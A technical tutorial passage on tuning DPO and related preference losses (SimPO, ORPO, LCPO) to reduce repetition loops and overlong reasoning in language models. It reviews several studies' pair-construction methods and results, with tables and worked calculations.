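$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\big[1+a\,(M-M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

With a base value β₀ of 0.1 and a = 0.5, a batch with an average margin 2 above the usual level would get β = 0.2. Setting β separately for each pair made training unstable. In a dataset that mixes loops with subtler comparisons, the rule would raise β for batches dominated by easily separated loops, so those batches would require less departure from the reference model.

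### Changing the reference

The reference need not be the model that training starts from, and Liu and colleagues tried stronger ones. With a better chat model built on the same base as the reference, the Mistral model's best score rose from 16.25 to 20.25. With the much larger Llama-3-70B, it reached only 15.37. Tulu-2, which derives from Llama 2, improved slightly with Llama-3-70B as its reference. With the Mistral chat model, it scored below its starting point, and its output broke down at β = 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model being trained. Both models did best at β = 1 when trained with the stronger reference that suited them.

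A compatible reference that stops reliably is appealing for reducing repetition. If the reference has s = 0.9 and the policy starts at s = 0.2, the margin on the two-copy pair starts negative and turns positive only when the policy stops more often than the reference. None of these experiments tested this on loops, and the reference would also need the skill learned in SFT.

*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) considers several reference models at once, with a weighted DPO loss for each, which makes the weights another setting to tune.

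Another approach, TR-DPO, updates the reference during training. By default, Hugging Face's implementation replaces the reference every 512 steps with a mixture of 60% current policy and 40% old reference. Yuan, Yu and colleagues compared TR-DPO with ordinary DPO in four settings, and TR-DPO scored 1.4 to 7.5 points higher on length-corrected AlpacaEval.

Updating the reference model shrinks the log-ratios, so pairs regain some of the weight they had lost. Suppose the 17-copy pair has reached 95% at β = 0.5 with s at 0.42. If the current model completely replaces the reference, the pair next reaches 95% at s = 0.59, where greedy decoding stops. But each update also makes the reference a less complete record of the original model, including its skill.

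### How LoRA supplies the reference

Ordinary DPO keeps two models in memory, the policy and the frozen reference. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the second copy unnecessary because it freezes the existing weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The network is the policy when the adapter is on, and turning it off restores the model from before DPO, which serves as the reference. The software runs each preference pair with the adapter on and off and subtracts the log-probabilities. A new adapter doesn't change the network's output, so the loss starts at the usual 0.693.

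This can go wrong if SFT also used an adapter. Switching off every adapter would then give the original pretrained model as the reference, which lacks the skill that DPO should preserve. The developer can merge the SFT adapter into the main weights first, or keep a frozen copy of it for the reference. Hugging Face specifies the model's state before DPO as the default reference, but the first logged loss is worth checking. A value clearly different from 0.693 suggests that the policy and the reference started out different.

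A developer who isn't using LoRA can save memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities before training. Because the reference and the pairs are fixed, only two numbers need to be stored for each pair, but the reference can't be updated later. For LoRA runs, Hugging Face suggests a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵, ten times the default. This increase changes the strength of training as much as β does.

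### Losses without a reference

Some methods drop the reference model, which saves memory and computation. They compare the policy's own probabilities for the two responses, so a pair no longer counts as correct just because the policy favors the preferred response more than the reference model did.

SimPO (simple preference optimization) compares the average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response to lead by a set amount γ:

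$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log p_\theta(y^-\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

|y| is the number of tokens in a response. Suppose the first Canberra copy is certain and each copy has seven tokens. The 17-copy pair is then wrongly ranked at s = 0.2 and becomes correctly ranked at about s = 0.49, close to where greedy decoding would begin to stop. In this example, SimPO's measure of success is nearer to the behaviour that matters than DPO's.

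ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) combines the SFT loss on the chosen response with a term that favours the chosen response over the rejected one by comparing their odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). ORPO uses the SFT term instead of a reference model to keep the policy close to good answers. The SFT term also raises the probability of the first copy, whose probability cancels out of a DPO pair.

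These replacements are necessary. When Liu and colleagues removed the reference and put nothing in its place, their best model scored 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO. Its answers were on average twice as long as the DPO model's and more than three and a half times as long as the SFT model's. It gave EOS more extreme probabilities in general, but distinguished less between the ends of chosen and rejected responses. Removing the reference without replacing it could therefore bring back the overlong outputs a developer was trying to fix.

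Whether the complete reference-free methods beat DPO depends partly on how well each method is tuned. ORPO had scored above a DPO model trained at β = 0.1, but Liu and colleagues got 16.25 from DPO at β = 0.01, compared with 14.7 for ORPO under similar conditions. Yuan, Yu and colleagues tried β = 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO, and SimPO still scored 3.3 to 6.4 points higher in all four of their setups, though none of the scores in these comparisons measures looping.

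The reference also matters less for some pairs than for others. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) treats it as a margin that differs from pair to pair and finds that this margin is closer to zero, on average, when the same model generates both responses. The short Canberra loop fits this description, because a gap of 1.39 at β = 0.1 shifts the margin by only 0.14. Dropping the reference would hardly change the first update on that pair, but it would remove the restraint on later updates.

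*RbtAct* uses a frozen SFT model as the reference and adds a small SFT term on the chosen responses for further protection. Adding this term is a sensible first adjustment when DPO reduces looping but makes the answers worse.

### What to monitor when tuning beta

No figure in the training log shows directly whether β suits this fault. A developer should generate answers to prompts kept out of training, with the same decoding rule and length limit as in actual use, and record three things at several checkpoints:

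- **Loop rate:** the share of outputs that repeat until they reach the limit.
- **Early stops:** the share that end before the task is complete. The test set needs prompts with long answers, such as full lists and multi-page documents.
- **Task score:** accuracy on the work the model learned in SFT, with some unrelated tasks to catch wider damage.

The logged margin already includes β, so a margin of 3 represents a log-ratio difference of 30 at β = 0.1 but only 6 at β = 0.5. Margins from runs with different β are comparable only after dividing each by its β. The average margin can also hide differences between pairs, so it is best to look at short and long loops separately.

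| What happens | Likely reason | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Loops remain, margins well below 3 | Too little training | More steps or a higher learning rate |
| Loops remain, margins above 3 | The pairs have lost most of their influence | A smaller β, or shorter rejected responses |
| Loops fall, early stops rise | EOS has become more probable in unfinished answers | An earlier checkpoint, a larger β, or pairs with long chosen responses |
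| Loops fall, task score drops | The policy has drifted from the SFT model | An earlier checkpoint, a larger β, or an added SFT term |

A reasonable first comparison uses β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 and keeps everything else the same. If all three values remove the loops, the developer should choose the one with the fewest early stops and the best task score, even if another has a larger margin.

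## Looping outputs as rejected samples: how the pairs are made and what training achieved

To use DPO against loops, a developer needs examples of loops and a clean response to go with each one. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Run the SFT model on many prompts from the intended task. Greedy decoding tends to produce the most loops.
2. Flag the outputs that loop, using a program that looks for repeated passages.
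3. Find a clean response to each of those prompts. It can be another sample from the same model, a reference answer or another model's output.
4. Remove pairs that would mislead training, for example because the clean response is wrong.
5. Train with DPO, with the loop as the rejected response and the SFT model as the reference.
6. Test the trained model on new prompts, checking the quality of its answers as well as the number of loops.

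Collecting looping outputs can take a lot of computation. If 2% of outputs loop, a developer has to generate about 250,000 outputs to collect 5,000 loops. Testing the trained model also takes many prompts, because loops are rare after successful training. A developer needs about 300 outputs in a row without a loop to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

Detection mistakes do more harm when building preference pairs than when measuring repetition. If the program flags a legitimate table because its rows look alike, DPO trains the model not to write tables. If it misses a loop, that loop may become a chosen response.

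The prompts that most often cause looping are the most likely to drop out of the dataset, because the model rarely produces a clean response to pair with the looping one. If the model loops on a prompt half the time, five samples include at least one clean response 97% of the time. If it loops 90% of the time, that falls to 41%. Prompts without a clean sample can stay in the dataset only if the clean response comes from another source.

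If the model repeats a finished answer, the developer can cut the output after the first copy, add an end-of-sequence (EOS) token and use the result as the chosen response. The chosen and rejected responses are then identical up to the point where the model should have stopped. This does not work when the loop starts before the answer is finished, because the shortened text would be incomplete.

### Sampling the model's own loops

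An early experiment took both responses in each pair from the model being trained. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, to continue web text. For each prompt, they generated one output with greedy decoding and another with beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once. They blocked the beam search from repeating any run of three tokens. If the greedy output repeated such a run, it became the rejected response and the beam search output became the chosen one. This gave 49,285 pairs.

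Before DPO, the model's greedy outputs contained an average of 15.21 repeated three-token runs, compared with 0.89 in the human-written continuations. DPO brought the average close to the human level. The outputs also shared more words with the human continuations than before, so the model had not simply replaced repetition with unrelated text. After DPO, the model no longer needed a rule blocking repetition to produce such text with greedy decoding.

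Liquid AI, a company that builds small models for phones and other devices, used a similar method on a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. According to the company's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (January 2026), the SFT model answered each prompt six times, five times with sampling and once with greedy decoding. Another language model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen response. If any of the six looped, a looping answer became the rejected response, whatever its score; otherwise, the lowest-scoring answer was rejected.

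Overriding the score makes sense because a judge might prefer a looping answer with good reasoning to a tidy answer that is wrong. The published accounts differ on whether the score is overridden. AI Engineer's *Everything I Learned Training Frontier Small Models* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Liquid AI's Maxime Labonne, describes choosing the rejected answer by score alone. It also reports using about one million prompts, or about six million outputs at six answers each.

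Liquid AI measured looping after each stage of training:

| Stage completed | Outputs that loop |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, before SFT | 15.74% |
| SFT | 14.98% |
| DPO | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

SFT hardly changed the rate of looping, although Labonne said its training data contained no loops. DPO then removed 71% of the remaining loops. The last stage rewarded answers that a program could verify and, early on, also penalized repeated n-grams. It removed 92% of the loops that remained after DPO.

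The DPO figure does not isolate the effect of rejecting loops. Many prompts presumably produced no loop, so their pairs trained the model on answer quality in general. The company also used a length-normalized loss, as it had for the earlier model family described in *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025). The 4.32% rate is not comparable with rates from other studies because the talk did not specify the test prompts, decoding settings or detection rule.

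### Writing the loops by rule

Wang and colleagues wrote their rejected responses instead of sampling them. They started from prompts that had made their banking model loop, created variants of these prompts, and checked that the variants also caused loops. They used the correct answer to each variant as the chosen response. The rejected responses contained 2, 4, 8 or 16 repetitions of a line.

The published example pairs can differ a lot in what a model can learn from them. In the pair for listing method calls, both responses have the same first four lines. The chosen one then gives the fifth call and ends, while the rejected one repeats the fourth, so the pair directly contrasts continuing the list with repeating a line.

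The diagram example is much less precise. The chosen diagram groups its steps into sections, while the rejected one has a title, a long series of nested conditions and too many closing statements at the end. The two differ almost from the start, so DPO also lowers the probability of many good lines in the rejected one. In the business rules example, the rejected response is more detailed than the chosen one even before it starts to repeat, so training on the pair also favours leaving out detail.

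Training ran for three passes over the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and took about four hours on four GPUs for each task. Loops became much rarer:

| Task | Test cases | Loop rate before DPO | Loop rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business rules | 30 | 13–30% | 0% |
| Method calls | 25 | 60% | 2% |
| Diagrams | 28 | 45% | 0% |

Some of these percentages do not fit the size of the test sets. One loop in 25 cases would be 4%, so a single pass cannot give 2%. The 2% could be one loop across two passes, but Wang and colleagues do not explain it. No whole number of loops in 28 cases gives 45% either.

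The range for business rules comes from two runs before training, with 4 and 9 loops in 30 cases, so looping could more than double between runs without any training. Wang and colleagues report that the improvement on every task is significant at p < 0.001, using Fisher's exact test, which estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least this large. For business rules, however, the same test gives p = 0.11 starting from 4 loops and p = 0.002 starting from 9. Chance is unlikely to explain the improvement on the other two tasks. Even so, a model that looped on 9% of prompts would have about a 6% chance of producing 30 outputs without a loop.

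Wang and colleagues also trained separate models on rejected responses with different numbers of repetitions:

| Repetitions in the rejected response | Business rules | Method calls | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| 8 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| All four lengths | 0% | 2% | 0% |

Rejected responses with longer loops worked better, as the stop-or-repeat model predicts for the start of training. In that model, at s = 0.2, a rejected response with eight copies raises the stopping probability 2.2 times as strongly as one with two. But the evidence is thin, since the 83 test cases produced about five loops after training with two repetitions and one or none after training with eight. All the versions removed most of the looping.

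The DPO results cover loops and processing time, but not whether the answers remained correct. This gap is significant because the chosen and rejected diagrams differ so much.

### Filtering an archive of old outputs

A developer who has kept the outputs of earlier models may already have plenty of loops. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, searched such an archive for prompts that had led to repetition. They were following a method from the 2024 paper on DeepSeek LLM, an early case of using DPO for this purpose. Their program flagged a response if it met any of three conditions:

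- A passage of more than 20 characters occurred at least seven times.
- A passage of more than 100 characters occurred at least twice in a row.
- The model kept repeating text until it ran out of context, the maximum amount of text it can process.

They then generated clean responses to the same prompts, which gave them about 40,000 pairs. Because several models had written these responses, they kept only pairs that resembled the output of the model they were about to train. They measured this with perplexity:

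$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\right)$$

T is the number of tokens in the response. Perplexity is low when the model gives each token a high probability. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2.

For each type of task, Kutalev and Markoff generated responses with their SFT model and set a limit at the 95th percentile of the responses' perplexity. They kept a pair only if both responses were below that limit. This left about 7,000 pairs for their 7-billion-parameter model and about 6,000 for a 29-billion-parameter one.

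The filter is probably a weak test of the rejected responses, because almost any long loop has a low perplexity. Suppose another model wrote a 50-token answer with a perplexity of 10 under the SFT model, then repeated it 19 more times. If the SFT model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.99, the perplexity of the whole response is only 1.13. The response would pass the filter even though the SFT model would rarely have written the first copy. Measuring perplexity only up to the start of the first repetition would better show whether a loop resembles the model's own output.

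Kutalev and Markoff tested the models on prompts known to cause repetition:

| Model | Outputs repeating until the context was full | Outputs with repeated passages |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, SFT | 2.19% | 11.7% |
| 7B, after DPO | 0.42% | 3.55% |
| 29B, SFT | 9.41% | 20.43% |
| 29B, after DPO | 2.42% | 8.71% |

Endless loops fell by 81% in the smaller model and 74% in the larger one. Shorter repetition fell less, by 70% and 57% respectively. The prompts were unusually difficult, so the looping rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use. The number of prompts is not public, so it is unclear how precise the rates are.

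To protect the models' other abilities, they chose training settings only from runs that had not lowered scores on standard tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. In their other DPO experiments, this led them to use learning rates of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸, ten to a hundred times lower than Hugging Face's default.

### Combining loops with judgements of quality

Cardoso and colleagues built pairs to improve transcription as well as reduce looping. They had four fine-tuned models transcribe each of 23,726 document pages. Adding the reference transcription gave five candidates and ten possible pairs per page, or 237,260 in all.

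A large vision-language model scored each transcription from 0 to 1,000 on completeness, accuracy, formatting and whether it followed the required data format. A second judge scored them too, but Cardoso and colleagues dropped its scores after a human review found the first judge more faithful and consistent. They averaged the four scores and selected pairs by these rules:

| Score of the better response | Gap required | Reason |
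|---|---|---|
| Below 800 | Pair discarded | Neither response is a good model to learn from |
| 800 to 899 | At least 400 | An imperfect answer is useful only against a much worse one |
| 900 or more | At least 200 | A small gap may reflect noise in the scores |

They deliberately kept looping outputs as rejected responses, unless the same output was the chosen response in another pair. This left 49,170 pairs, about 21% of the total.

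Most of these pairs probably contained no loop. The four models produced about 95,000 transcriptions. If they looped on 1% to 3% of pages, as most of the SFT models did in later tests, they produced roughly 1,000 to 3,000 loops, each of which could appear in at most four pairs. DPO therefore mainly trained models to tell good transcriptions from poor ones.

Cardoso and colleagues trained five models and tested them on 496 other pages. Converting the percentages into pages makes it easier to see how large the changes were. The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the transcription matches the correct text:

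| Model | Looping pages, SFT | Looping pages, SFT and DPO | Quality, SFT | Quality, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 | 2 or 3 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 7 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80 | 20 | 0.640 | 0.654 |

Looping fell in all five models, by 59.4% on average. The paper gives olmOCR's looping rate after DPO as 0.60% in one table and 0.40% in another. The average uses the higher figure and would be about 63% with the lower one.

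The headline reduction of 87.6%, for Nanonets, is a drop from eight looping pages to one. The larger Qwen model's drop from eight to five could easily be due to chance. The evidence from Gemma is much stronger, since 60 fewer pages looped, and the improvement in all five models also counts in favour of DPO.

The smaller Qwen model is a warning against looking only at loops. Its quality fell from 0.819 to 0.793, even though fewer of its outputs ran to the limit. SFT had also caused much of its looping in the first place. Before any fine-tuning, the model looped on only three pages, so DPO undid only part of the increase. (SFT was still worthwhile, because the original model's quality score was 0.549.)

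It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from DPO itself, because none of the comparisons included SFT models given further SFT on the same pages. The DPO pages included the SFT evaluation set, about 7,800 pages on which the models had not yet trained. SFT on those pages might also have reduced looping. The SFT method mattered too. When Cardoso and colleagues fine-tuned olmOCR with LoRA instead of updating all its weights, it looped on three pages without any DPO.

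The gains can also disappear when a developer quantizes the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory and often time. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, the DPO-trained Nanonets model still looped on only one page. With 4-bit weights, it looped on 55 pages, or 11.09%, and its quality score fell to 0.831. The final test should therefore use the version of the model that the developer will deploy.

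### Would more supervised fine-tuning have worked?

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison with SFT, but for the related problem of agents that repeat a tool call and get the same result. An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling a tool and reading the result before it acts again. Unlike an endless text, each repeated call ends properly, but in both cases the model repeats something it has already finished.

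Both responses in each pair came from the agent's own runs. The rejected response was a repeated call, and the chosen response was the first later call in the same run that was different and not itself a repetition. For example, an agent counting clusters of servers kept searching for an unvisited server and finding the same one, until it eventually marked that server as visited. The resulting pair trains the agent to mark the server instead of searching again. If an agent never escaped the repetition, there was no chosen response and so no pair.

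Chen, Singh and colleagues used 8,000 of these pairs to train Qwen3-8B, with β = 0.05. They tested it on 300 new tasks, in which the agent had to summarize its history whenever it grew too long, and compared it with several other forms of training:

| Training | Tasks with a repeated call | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% |
| SFT on successful runs | 42.7% | 21.3% |
| SFT on runs with the full history | 43.7% | 26.3% |
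| DPO on pairs ranked by task success | 34.7% | 25.7% |
| DPO with repeated calls rejected | 6.1% | 25.9% |

SFT reduced repetition, but far less than DPO with the repeated calls as rejected responses. DPO on pairs ranked by success still left repetition in about a third of tasks, so the content of the rejected responses made a large difference.

The comparison between SFT and DPO is not perfectly controlled, because SFT used whole runs while DPO focused on the moments when the agent had repeated itself. SFT on only the chosen calls would show how much the rejected calls added. Still, the comparison is the best evidence here that showing a model both good behaviour and the specific mistake is more effective than showing it good behaviour alone.

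After DPO, the agent took 4.7 steps per task instead of 15 and solved about as many tasks, so most of the steps it dropped were apparently not helping. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the share of tasks with a repeated call fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, and the share solved rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

### Written loops or sampled loops?

Loops written by a program take less work to produce than on-policy samples, which are generated by the model being trained. The program can turn one correct answer into rejected responses of any length, each with exactly the same opening as the chosen response. With on-policy samples, the developer has to generate many outputs and then find clean ones similar enough to the looping ones to pair with them.

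On-policy samples are useful because they contain the mistakes the model actually makes. Suppose a training step changes the scores of two tokens so that the odds of starting a repetition fall by a factor of 7.4. If the model was repeating half the time at that point, the probability drops from 50% to 12%. If a program inserted the repetition at a point where the model would have repeated only once in a thousand times, the same step barely changes what the model writes there, so training on that example helps only if the effect carries over to other places.

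The distinction between written and real loops matters most at the start. After a few copies, a written loop closely resembles a real one, because the model gives further copies a high probability whoever wrote the first few. Wang and colleagues also modelled their loops on real failures. In their method-call example, the repeated line is the one their model got stuck on in production.

Their reductions of 97% to 100% are larger than those from sampled loops, but this does not show that program-written loops are better. The larger reductions came from training and testing on three narrow tasks, while Kutalev and Markoff and Liquid AI worked with general-purpose models. No study has trained the same model on both kinds of loop. A fair test would use the same prompts, chosen responses and loop lengths, and vary only whether a program or the model wrote the rejected response.

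Indirect evidence comes from three experiments by Kutalev and Markoff on general answer quality, in which the trained model competed with the SFT model:

| Source of the responses | Pairs | Comparisons won | Types of task that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models | about 200,000 | 57% | Several |
| Various sources, filtered by perplexity | about 380,000 | 64% | 2 of 10, slightly |
| The model itself | about 11,000 | 64% | None |

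Training on a small set of the model's own responses worked as well as training on a filtered set 35 times its size, and did less damage. Better labels may be part of the reason, since three people had to agree on every pair in the smallest set.

Loops may transfer between models more easily than general preferences do. Cardoso and colleagues trained all five models on outputs from four that had done well after SFT. Gemma had the lowest quality of the five, so its outputs were probably not included, yet its looping fell by 75%. A developer with few loops can reasonably start with written ones or those from a similar model. Any loops the trained model still produces can then supply the next set of pairs.

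None of these studies establishes which β is best for loops. Wang and colleagues do not report the value they used, and neither do Cardoso and colleagues. *FOCUS & RePAIR* used 0.1, close to the 0.05 in the agent experiment, for a DPO baseline trained on repetitive and non-repetitive text.

### Training only on the token that starts the loop

A looping response can contain thousands of tokens, but the repetition starts at one token partway through. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) describes a method related to DPO that trains only at that position. The program looks for a passage that occurs at least four times in a row and covers at least 60 characters, then goes back to where the second copy begins. The token the model picked there is the rejected one, and up to 20 other tokens to which the model gave a fairly high probability are the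 chosen ones.

Using several chosen tokens spreads out the probability, so training does not just replace one overused word with another. The loss also keeps most of the vocabulary close to the reference model while letting the chosen and rejected tokens move more freely.

In an early version of one Liquid AI model, the most common tokens to start a loop were "the", "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait". These words are useful in most contexts, and suppressing them too strongly damaged the model's reasoning, so Liquid AI limited how often each appeared among the rejected tokens.

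Training on about 20,000 examples reduced this model's loop rate on difficult prompts from 10.2% to 1.4%. In Qwen3.5-4B, another small reasoning model, the rate fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. Both models also scored higher on mathematics and programming tests. Liquid AI attributes the higher scores to the removal of loops that had kept the models from giving answers, since the training taught them nothing new about either subject.

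*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes adding this method between SFT and reinforcement learning, with rejected tokens taken from the models' own looping outputs.

These loops mostly occur while a model is still working on a problem, when several words could continue the solution. After a finished answer, the right alternative to repeating it is EOS. The program discards candidate tokens that are very short or contain no letters or digits, so a developer who wants to fix repeated answers should check that it keeps EOS.

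Liquid AI ended training when the chosen tokens had become more likely than the rejected one in only 35% of the examples. This typically cut loop rates from 20–30% to 1–2%. Longer training tended to make the model worse and often created new loops.

Even a well-timed run can expose other places where the model starts to repeat, because suppressing one token raises the probability of others. Liquid AI found it helpful to collect loops from the newly trained model and run the procedure again.

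## Correct but overlong answers as rejected samples

The Canberra reply that goes on to discuss Sydney and offers more capitals is correct and contains no loop. Whether it is too long depends on what the user wanted. A program can recognize a loop from the text alone, but to show that an answer is too long, a developer needs a shorter, equally good answer to the same prompt.

The usual method is to sample several answers from the model, check which are correct, and label the shortest correct answer as chosen and a longer correct one as rejected. Most studies of such pairs use reasoning models, whose answers can run to thousands of tokens, and mathematics problems, whose results a program can check.

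### Building a pair from several answers

Suppose a model answers one problem five times:

| Length in tokens | Result | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Wrong | Unused |
| 400 | Correct | Chosen |
| 500 | Correct | Unused, because it is hardly longer than the chosen answer |
| 900 | Correct | Rejected |
| 1,100 | Wrong | Rejected |

These roles follow the rules that Kimi Team (2025) used in *Kimi k1.5* to shorten a reasoning model's answers. A correct answer is rejected only if it is at least 1.5 times as long as the chosen one, while a wrong answer only has to be longer than the chosen one.

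Without the correctness check, the wrong 300-token answer would be the chosen response, and DPO would make that mistake more likely. A check of only the final result can still pass a correct guess. Kimi Team excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from its reinforcement learning data for this reason. Guessing is a bigger problem when pairs are selected by length, because an answer with no working is likely to be the shortest. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) avoids such extremes by never choosing a solution of fewer than 100 tokens.

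Under these rules, the chosen response is the shorter one in every pair, including pairs where the rejected response is both long and wrong, and no pair penalizes a short wrong answer. The model can therefore satisfy every preference by being brief, without becoming more accurate.

Wrong answers are also often long because the problem is hard. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per question from two small reasoning models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, correct answers averaged 2,460 tokens in one model and 2,907 in the other, while wrong answers averaged 6,106 and 6,521. Rejecting the long answers discourages long reasoning on the problems that may need it most. To teach correctness as well, a developer could add pairs with a longer correct answer as the chosen sample and a short wrong answer as the rejected one.

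Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, compared several kinds of pair. They sampled 16 answers to each of 1,389 mathematics problems from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and sorted the problems by how often it was right. They trained with their own loss, LCPO, which has no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LCPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\bar p^{+}}{1-\bar p^{+}}-\log\frac{\bar p^{-}}{1-\bar p^{-}}\right),\qquad \bar p=p_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

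Here p̄ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. This is the odds comparison from ORPO without the SFT term. The original model answered 92.2% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, correctly:

| Training problems | Chosen | Rejected | Tokens saved on MATH-500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | Shortest | Longest | 52% | 91.4% |
| Sometimes solved | Shortest correct | Longest wrong | 42% | 91.8% |
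| Never solved | Shortest | Longest | 26% | 92.0% |

Rejecting wrong answers saved fewer tokens, and accuracy differed by only two problems. Even the last row, where every chosen answer was wrong, shows no real damage. However, the training was brief, and the model already gets 92% of the test right, so the test is a weak check for harm.

Hong and colleagues attribute the smaller savings to the length of the chosen answers, which averaged 2,232 tokens for the problems the model always solved and over 3,600 for the others. Truncation could also have contributed. The training limit was about 2,300 tokens, so if the software cut off longer responses, many of the longer chosen answers would have lost their end-of-sequence (EOS) token.

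Su and colleagues used SimPO to favour shorter answers without checking whether they were correct. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, probably because the shortest of the ten samples was already correct for more than 60% of questions. Most of the reduction in tokens came from wrong answers, while correct ones became 10% to 25% shorter. An average over all answers can therefore overstate how much shorter the correct ones have become.

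### How many tokens the pairs save

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first studies of this method. When asked to add 2 and 3, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first solution was correct and took 39 tokens. On three sets of mathematics problems, when this model or DeepSeek-R1 reached a correct answer, its first solution already contained that answer more than 92% of the time.

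For each training problem, they sampled ten answers, discarded the wrong ones and paired the shortest with the longest. These averaged 1,051 and 2,259 tokens. In early trials, rejecting the longest sample worked better than rejecting the greedy answer, perhaps because the contrast was clearer. The first five rows below compare ways of training on these answers:

| Training | Chosen response | Tokens on MATH-500 | Accuracy |
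|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,408 | 93.0% |
| SFT | Shortest sample | 2,360 | 93.2% |
| DPO | Shortest sample | 1,930 | 94.0% |
| DPO with an added SFT term | Shortest sample | 2,016 | 91.6% |
| SimPO | Shortest sample | 1,872 | 92.4% |
| SimPO | Cut after the first correct solution | 1,016 | 91.0% |
| SimPO | Cut after the second correct solution | 1,331 | 92.8% |

DPO removed 20% of the tokens, while SFT on the same short answers removed only 2%. Accuracy differs little among the first five rows, by at most 12 problems in 500.

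Cutting the chosen answer after its first correct solution saved far more but lost ten problems compared with the original model. Keeping a second solution, which often served as a check, recovered nine of them and still saved 45%. (The paper's introduction gives the saving on this test as 48.6%, which is actually the figure for ASDIV, a set of elementary-school problems.)

Kimi Team compared DPO with three other ways of shortening answers: averaging the weights of a long-answer and a short-answer model, SFT on the shortest of eight samples, and reinforcement learning with a length penalty. Reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy for the number of tokens used. The model trained this way scored 60.8% on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 difficult problems, with an average of 3,272 tokens. The full-length model scored 77.5%, so even the best shortening method lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage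 points. Kimi Team's report shows DPO's result only on a chart.

Hong and colleagues report that training with ordinary DPO (β = 0.1) on about 400 pairs from problems the model always solved shortened its answers by 33% on MATH-500 and 37% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on MATH-500 and rose by 1.0 point on GSM8K. LCPO shortened answers by 52% and 53%, respectively.

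In the same comparison, SimPO shortened answers by only 11% on MATH-500 and not at all on GSM8K, although it had been slightly better than DPO at this in the earlier study. SimPO may have needed more training, since its learning rate was a tenth of DPO's and every method trained for only 50 steps. *SteadyThought* (2026), which addresses the opposite problem, too little reasoning, favours SimPO for its length normalization.

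DPO does not always shorten reasoning. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a DPO baseline whose answers stayed at 98% to 101% of their original length in three tests.

### Fewer tokens can mean more steps

The correct answer with the fewest tokens does not always have the fewest steps. In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) give two ways of adding 147, 264, 189 and 200. One takes 242 tokens in 13 small steps, and the other takes 348 tokens in six longer steps. Only 34% of the shortest correct answers they sampled also had the fewest steps.

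The method combines 16 sampled answers to a problem, merges steps that mean the same thing, and looks for a route that is short in both tokens and steps. A correct answer becomes a rejected response if it has at least five more steps than the chosen one and at least 1.5 times as many tokens. A wrong answer becomes one if it has more steps and more tokens than the chosen one. The loss is DPO plus an SFT term on the chosen answer.

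Pan and colleagues also tested the Kimi method on the same 7-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024 it reduced tokens by 16% but raised the average number of steps from 253 to 306. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, accuracy fell from 31% to 17%. The training problems were all mathematics, so the brevity the model learned from them may have transferred poorly to code. A smaller model showed no such drop, and ChainPrune raised the larger model's score to 35%.

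The better results could come from the merged answers, the SFT term or both. Chen, Xu and colleagues found that adding an SFT term to DPO made answers slightly longer and less accurate, so the term does not always help.

Results on easier and harder mathematics show where accuracy is at risk:

| Training | Easier test | Tokens | Accuracy, points | AIME 2024: tokens | AIME 2024: accuracy, points |
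|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, two solutions kept, 32B | GSM8K | −46% | +1.2 | −46% | −3.3 |
| LCPO, 7B | GSM8K | −53% | +1.1 | −49% | −2.7 |
| LCPO, 1.5B | GSM8K | −62% | −0.5 | −46% | +0.4 |
| Kimi method, 7B | AMC 2023 | −21% | −3.6 | −16% | −3.5 |
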